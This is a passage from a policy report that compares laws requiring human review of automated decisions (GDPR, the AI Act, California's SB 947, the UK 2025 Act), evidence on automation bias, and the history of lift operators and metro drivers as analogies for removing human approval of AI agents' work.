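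That chance may well be lower. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". A company that decides the software was only one factor will send no notices, and its employees may never learn that it used software. Once someone shows that it did, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it complied with the law. But employees can't sue under the Act. They depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor, or on a separate statute that lets workers pursue penalties under the Labor Code.

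The law is also narrower than the first version, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes him as objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools. The vetoed version covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as dismissal, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). During 2026 legislators also removed the workers' own right to sue and the provisions on "deactivation" (cutting off a gig worker's account). The narrower bill still passed the Assembly on a party-line vote of 53 to 14. California Farm Bureau opposed it because of the burden on employers, according to its article *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice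 Bills*. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that companies which gain from replacing people would work to change the rules, and the bill's history fits that prediction, although Newsom had a point about harmless tools.

### Britain moves the human to after the decision

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, the new provisions have counted a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This definition is better than the EU's because it makes clear that rubber-stamping doesn't count as involvement. But the new rules are looser, and let an organisation make most significant decisions by software alone as long as it tells the people affected, lets them respond, and has a person intervene if they ask. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health records,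 so they would cover an employer whose ranking used sick leave.

Human review on request reaches only people who ask for it, and they may be few. The health research organisation KFF found that private American health plans for older people refused 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed, so fewer than one refusal in ten was reversed. People with weak cases probably appeal less often, and KFF didn't separate decisions by software from decisions by staff. People who lose a job are also more likely to object than people refused a scan. But if few people request review, most errors can remain even when every review is done well.

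| Law | Applies | The ten-minute confirmation | What the company would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Now | Probably a token gesture, so the decision is prohibited unless an exception applies | Give the decision to someone who really considers each case |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 | Arguable, since the Act sets no minimum time | Train and support the manager, tell workers in advance, keep logs |
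| California, SB 947 | From July 2027 | Probably a violation, because nobody corroborated the output | Check each employee's data or file, and send notices |
| UK, 2025 Act | Now | Probably not meaningful, but lawful with safeguards if the data are not sensitive | Tell the employees and review again when they ask |

Employment law may protect the 200 better than any of these. A British employer that plans to make 100 or more people redundant at one site must start consulting their representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal, whether or not it used software.

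### Green's two objections

Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and some required officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

He objects that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. In the experiments he reviews, people defer to software when it is wrong, overrule it when it is right, and struggle to judge whether it is right. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding a person who almost always agrees with the software, and letting people overrule the software doesn't help if they do it badly. Policies that require "meaningful" involvement don't specify how to achieve it.

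He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed tools seem legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score with a secret formula when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The defendant couldn't examine how the program had scored him, and the court accepted this partly because the judge had discretion.

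Good evidence supports the claim about ability, though not for every kind of work. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether agencies would have given up their tools if lawmakers hadn't offered human oversight as a solution. In California, at least, the legislature's alternative to human review was less regulation, not a ban on the software.

### How often reviewers change the outcome

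Officials who are allowed to overrule software seldom do. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The audit group Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's rating in 95% of cases.

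These rates don't prove that the reviews were empty, just as the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in coding didn't. Experiments are more informative when the researchers know that the advice is bad. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them about 90% of the time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test of hiring and lending decisions with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

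The best evidence that people can correct a score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer a child abuse hotline see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate. A technical fault once produced wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that relying on the software alone would have meant investigating Black children at a rate 20% higher than white children, and that the staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Unlike the manager with the list, these workers had information beyond what the software gave them, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

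Overriding an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have done. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A law that simply rewarded disagreement would mostly encourage judges whose overrides make decisions worse.

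### Duties that an inspector could check

Some legal scholars accept much of this evidence and conclude that the laws are too vague. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should first decide what the person is there to do, then design the whole arrangement so that she can do it. Catching errors is one possible purpose. Someone about to lose a job may also deserve to have a person listen, and a reviewer could do that well even if she seldom changed the result. The manager in the example neither catches errors nor listens.

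More specific duties could cover four things, some of which look more promising than others. Time is the easiest to specify. Spending twenty minutes on each of 200 dismissals would cost the company $4,000 at $60 an hour, which is trivial next to 200 salaries. Under the same rule, a lender with a million applications a year would need about 333,000 hours, or roughly 200 full-time staff. That would add $20 to the cost of each application, which is a lot for a loan that earns the lender $100. A time requirement could therefore survive cost pressure for dismissals, which are rare and important, but probably not for small loans, where lenders would look for an exception or lobby for one.

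Real authority over layoffs would include the power to return a shorter list of names. A manager who must cut exactly 200 jobs has to replace every name she removes, and the obvious replacement is the next one on the software's list.

Training is the least promising remedy for automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This is discouraging because the AI Act relies so heavily on the overseer's competence and awareness.

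Recording overrides would help most if agreement were recorded too. In 2024 Privacy International published documents about a tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement in Britain. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one, so agreeing was less work. Requiring a reason either way would remove that bias, though officials can paste the same sentence into every file. An inspector could learn more by applying a test that Hsu and colleagues proposed for AI agents. The company would add to the dismissal list ten employees whom it had no ground to dismiss, count how many of them the manager removed, and take the rest off before anyone received a letter. None of the four laws requires such a test.

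Green would move the burden to an earlier stage, as aviation authorities do. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would then have a say. He proposes this for government, and private employers would resist it, but case-by-case review misses the most important choice in the example, which is what the score counts. The company made that choice before the manager saw any names. She could spend twenty minutes on each employee and still confirm 200 dismissals based on a formula that treats sick leave as poor performance. To prevent that, a person would have to approve the scoring rule before the software ran and check a sample of its results before anyone drew up a list.

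## Lift operators and metro drivers after automation

None of these laws is old enough to show whether the person it requires will still matter in thirty years, but lifts and metro trains have a longer record. Lifts could run without an operator by 1900, and metro lines could run without staff on board by 1981. Lift operators almost disappeared once owners no longer needed them in busy buildings, but most metro lines still have staff on the train.

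### Half a century of automatic lifts with operators

Early lift operators controlled the car's speed by hand, judged by eye when it was level with the floor, and worked the doors. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) describes passengers leaping into the car just before the operator shut the door, which was dangerous for anyone who tripped. Manufacturers added safety bumpers and automatic stopping, and by 1900 they had a lift that needed no operator. But people who stepped in and saw nobody at the controls walked out again to look for the operator.

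Passengers' fear only partly explains why lifts kept their operators for fifty years after push-button control was invented. Early push-button lifts answered one call at a time, which was fine for a small block of flats but not for an office tower where hundreds of people arrive at nine o'clock. In the towers, manufacturers automated only part of the job. *Otis Elevator Company*, a history of the manufacturer, describes lifts that stopped accurately by themselves from twice the speed an operator could manage by hand. The Chrysler and Empire State buildings both had them, but an operator still rode in the car, pressed the floor buttons and set it moving. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* gives two reasons why operators stayed on: the lifts still needed them for some essential operations, and passengers felt safer with them there. Otis began selling a system that could coordinate a whole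 bank of office lifts without operators only around 1950.

The number of lift operators grew while the machines improved. The US census counted about 40,000 in 1920 and about 90,000 in 1950, as cities put up more tall buildings. The number then fell quickly. In 1963 Thomas Shortman, the president of a building workers' union, said that New York had 10,000 operators, down from 35,000 in 1950, according to a news report reproduced by Realtime1960s. He expected the job to disappear from the city within a decade. It lasted longer than that, but the census stopped counting it as a separate occupation after 1990.

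Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Many had disappeared, some because demand for the service fell (boardinghouse keepers) and others because a new technology replaced it (telegraph operators). Elevator operators were the only disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Elsewhere, machines took over some of the work and people still did the rest. In the nineteenth century, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because people bought much more of the cheaper cloth.

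The lifts of the 1930s fit this pattern, since one or two remaining tasks were enough to keep a person in every car. But Bessen counted jobs, not how much of the work people checked. An occupation can grow while human attention per unit of work falls sharply, since a weaver who tends many looms sees far less of each yard than one who weaves by hand.

### What ended the operator's job

New York's lift operators went on strike on 24 September 1945. Thousands of other workers were still idle on the fifth day, when the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). New Hampshire Public Radio reports that the strike cost $100 million in lost taxes.

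Landlords had reason to know how much they depended on their operators well before this strike, which popular accounts often treat as the turning point. Operators and other building workers had struck successfully in Manhattan's Garment District in 1934, as Elevator World's *A Tin Hat at the Elevator Historical Society* recounts, yet operators were still common in 1950. Technology that gave owners of busy buildings a good alternative to operators became available between those dates. The later strike must have reminded owners of their dependence, and it probably made them more eager to buy the new technology.

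Wages gave building owners a continuing reason to automate. If an operator earned $2,600 a year in the early 1950s and a car needed two shifts, staffing the car would have cost $5,200 a year, and a $30,000 conversion would have paid for itself in under six years. Lift operators were also more expensive per passenger than train drivers. If both earned $30 an hour today, an operator who carries 100 people an hour would cost 30 cents a ride, and a driver who carries 1,000 would cost 3 cents.

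Operators' unions argued that passengers needed protection. In a 1953 clipping in the Pessimists Archive, Dwyer, president of a union representing 4,000 operators and starters, said operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment houses. He also told tenants that automatic lifts wouldn't lower their rent. He may well have been right on both points. Ten years later, according to the report that quoted Shortman, some young women in New York refused to board an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people were in it, although police had no figures showing a rise in crime.

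Owners, manufacturers and legislators found cheaper ways to deal with this fear. Manufacturers fitted alarms, emergency telephones and stop buttons, and Otis advertised its automatic lifts heavily in the 1950s. Some new buildings had television cameras. New York State law requires a mirror in the self-service lifts of apartment buildings so that people can see whether anyone is inside before they enter, but nobody had to show that a mirror protected passengers as well as an attendant did. The American safety code requires locks that stop a car from moving while a landing door is open, but does not require an attendant in an automatic lift.

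Lift operators lasted longest where the owner faced little competition. New York's transit authority kept attendants in the push-button lifts at several deep stations in upper Manhattan into this century.

### Four grades of metro

Railway engineers usually describe metro automation in four grades. The examples come from London and Paris.

| Grade | What the system does | What staff on the train do | Example |
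|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast | A driver accelerates, brakes and works the doors | Bakerloo line |
| 2 | Drives from one station to the next | A driver works the doors, starts each run and takes over after a fault | Victoria line |
| 3 | Drives with nobody in the cab | An attendant works the doors and can take over | Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | Runs the whole service | None needed | Paris Line 1 |

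Grade 2 is close to what this report calls the middle level. The train does a defined piece of work, stops, and waits until a person has checked the doors and the platform and pressed the start buttons. The Victoria line has run this way since 1968, which suggests that the middle level is not always a brief stage on the way to full delegation.

*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the international public transport association UITP, gives the most complete count of grade 4 lines. At the end of 2023, 60 of the 202 cities with a metro had at least one. These lines made up 14% of all metro lines and, at 2,279 km, 11% of total length, so about 86% of lines still had a driver or an attendant on board. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 km in the same year, perhaps because it defined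 metros more narrowly. Riyadh has since opened a 176 km driverless network, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025).

Driverless metro lines are spreading quickly. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and projected that the total would triple by 2023 if every confirmed project stayed on schedule, but it slightly more than doubled.

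Most of this growth comes from new lines, where engineers can design the track, platforms and trains together. But on UITP's figures, the world's metros grew by about 9,500 km between 2013 and 2023, and grade 4 lines by only about 1,600 km. Even if all the driverless track was new, staff still rode the trains on roughly five-sixths of the added length. The cost of converting old infrastructure cannot explain that. Where wages are low, removing a driver saves less, and some cities were presumably cautious about a system they had not run before.

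### Paris Line 1

Line 1, the oldest metro line in Paris, opened in 1900. It is about 17 km long and one of the busiest on the network. RATP, the city's transport operator, converted it from grade 2 to grade 4 between 2007 and 2012 without any long closures. Engineers installed doors along the platform edges, mostly at night. The first driverless trains began running among the crewed ones in November 2011, and the last driver left in December 2012. The project cost about €630 million, including new trains.

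RATP agreed with its unions that no driver would lose their job. The roughly 220 drivers on the line moved to other lines or trained as supervisors. RATP could promise this fairly easily because most of its other lines still needed drivers and some of its staff retire every year.

The conversion would not have paid for itself through saved wages alone. At an illustrative €60,000 a year each, 220 drivers cost about €13 million a year, while interest at 3% on €630 million is nearly €19 million. The project made sense because RATP had to replace ageing trains anyway and because driverless trains can run closer together. The shortest gap between trains fell from 105 seconds to 85, which allows almost a quarter more trains an hour. Driverless lines also keep running when drivers strike, as Lines 1 and 14 did during the pension strikes of December 2019.

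Most of the money went on equipment that made the driver's remaining checks unnecessary. A driver checks that nobody has fallen from the platform or got caught in a door, and platform doors prevent most of those accidents without anyone looking. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, which covers several such conversions including Madrid's Line 6, lists platform doors, staffing and emergency management among the things an operator has to plan.

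### London: too expensive to convert

London Underground is still hiring drivers. It recruited more than 500 in two years, partly for new trains on the Piccadilly line, according to the Morning Star's *Union calls for more women to become Tube drivers* (2026).

The British government wanted the opposite. During the pandemic it made work on driverless trains a condition of emergency funding for Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Tube. In a paper that leaked around the same time, TfL estimated that conversion would cost about £7 billion and judged it poor value. London has roughly 3,500 Tube drivers. If each costs £90,000 a year with pension contributions, removing them all would save £315 million a year. At 3% interest, the savings would take about 37 years to repay £7 billion, and longer if TfL replaced the drivers with attendants. Some tunnels are so narrow that passengers can only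 leave a stopped train through its ends, which makes it harder to run trains with no staff.

Drivers' unions oppose driverless trains, and their opposition would have made conversion more expensive. But the government was willing to confront the unions and still didn't pay for the conversion, which suggests that the expense mattered more than the unions' opposition.

The current dispute is about a different issue, TfL's plan for a voluntary four-day week. Members of the RMT union began a 24-hour strike over the plan on 26 November 2026, and the union has announced seven more strike days up to February, according to LBC's *London Underground drivers to begin 24-hour strike as passengers warned of disruption* (2026). Aslef, the other drivers' union, backs the plan, and its members are working. TfL expected no trains on the Circle and Piccadilly lines on the first day. Strikes like this make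 automation more valuable to TfL, much as the 1945 strike did for New York's landlords, but the narrow tunnels remain an obstacle.

### New York: a second person by contract

Most subway trains in New York have a driver and a conductor, who works the doors. *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders*, a report by the Effective Transit Alliance, a campaign group that wants smaller crews, describes how crews shrank to two. Early trains had hand-operated doors and needed a conductor at the end of each car. In the 1920s the city began fitting equipment that let one person work all the doors, and by the 1930s every train had a crew of two.

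Few other metro systems still use two-person crews. New York University researchers found them on fewer than 6.25% of more than 400 lines in 36 cities, according to the Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*. The rest had one operator or none, according to the institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has run some trains with one person since 2005. In 2022 it estimated that doing so everywhere would save $221 million a year (Streetsblog NYC, *The Price is Wrong*, 2022). The head of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, has put the figure at more than $440 million, the Marron Institute reports. At about 1.2 billion rides a year, the savings would be 18 to 37 cents a ride. One-person operation needs cameras and screens that let the driver see the doors,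 but not platform walls or driverless trains. The cost of conversion therefore cannot be the main obstacle.

In June 2025 New York's legislature voted almost unanimously to require a conductor on nearly every subway train. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December, saying it could cost $10 million a year and keep the MTA from getting the full benefit of new trains and signals, according to amNewYork's *Hochul vetos two person crews on NYC subways*. Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025) quotes the Effective Transit Alliance comparing the bill to a law that put an operator back in every lift.

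The veto changed little, because the conductor's job rests on a contract. *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews* quotes the president of Local 100 of the Transport Workers Union (TWU), who said the contract prevents the MTA from expanding one-person operation unilaterally. The contract was due to expire in May 2026, but New York law keeps the terms of an expired public-sector contract in force until the parties agree on a new one. On 20 November the local's executive committee rejected a tentative agreement because of harsher penalties for absenteeism, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). The conductor therefore stays by default, and the MTA would have to offer the union something in return for a smaller crew. A crew clause fixes the number of crew, as the two-pilot rule does for airliners,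 but the union and the MTA can bargain it away without having to show that a smaller crew is safe.

The union also says riders want conductors. TWU's *Keep Conductors on New York City's Subway Trains* (2026) reports a poll of 1,517 riders in which 86% believed uniformed conductors deter crime and harassment, and 61% opposed fully automated trains. The union paid for the poll, and only 52% of the respondents lived in New York City. As with consumers' stated preferences about AI, nobody asked them to choose between a conductor and cheaper or more frequent service. Dwyer made almost the same case for lift operators in 1953, but passengers got used to riding without them.

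### Which of these would hold for software

The cost of conversion has protected metro drivers better than anything else, but most software costs very little to convert. RATP needed about five years to take the drivers off one line, while Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual coders a week after announcing it. In the opening example, extra checks cost $405,000 a year. Saving that amount for ten years would justify spending about $3.5 million on a conversion, at 3% interest, and changing a permission setting costs almost nothing.

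But an agent that works on a bank's forty-year-old payment system, for example, may need new interfaces, a test copy of the data and a way to reverse its actions before anyone can sensibly leave it unsupervised. These are the software equivalent of platform doors and can be slow to build. Still, a developer who has built them for one customer can often sell them to the next at little extra cost, whereas RATP had to build new platform doors for every station on Line 4 when it converted that line as well.

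Rail operators also get few chances to decide whether to keep drivers. They replace trains every thirty or forty years, so a city that orders a new fleet with cabs has probably settled the question for a generation. Firms renew software contracts every year or so and receive updates far more often, so they repeatedly have to decide whether to keep a reviewer, each time with a better agent.

A union contract can protect jobs whatever technology is used, so it could protect software reviewers as well as it protects conductors. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI in their 2023 contract. But few programmers belong to a union, and competition would make such contracts harder to keep. Customers can buy software from a firm that has no such contract, while subway riders can't take the same line with a rival company that uses smaller crews. I expect crew clauses for AI work to last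 mainly in public agencies and other places where the work can't move.

Public trust would probably do less to keep software reviewers involved than it did to keep lift operators. Passengers in 1900 could see that a lift had no operator and walk out, but software users would not see that a reviewer was missing.

Staff's other duties are harder to assess. Conductors help in evacuations and can calm a drunk passenger, and automatic doors don't remove these duties. Similarly, a programmer who reviews colleagues' changes also learns how the system works. Employers may keep reviewers for that benefit, but it is no reason to require human approval of each plan.

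Removing human approval is at least easier to reverse than automating the metro. The trains on Line 1 have no ordinary driver's cab, so putting drivers back would require rebuilding or replacing the fleet. A firm that has turned off human approval can turn it on again the same afternoon, after an accident or a frightening report from a competitor, but this only helps if the firm still employs people who have kept up their skill at checking.
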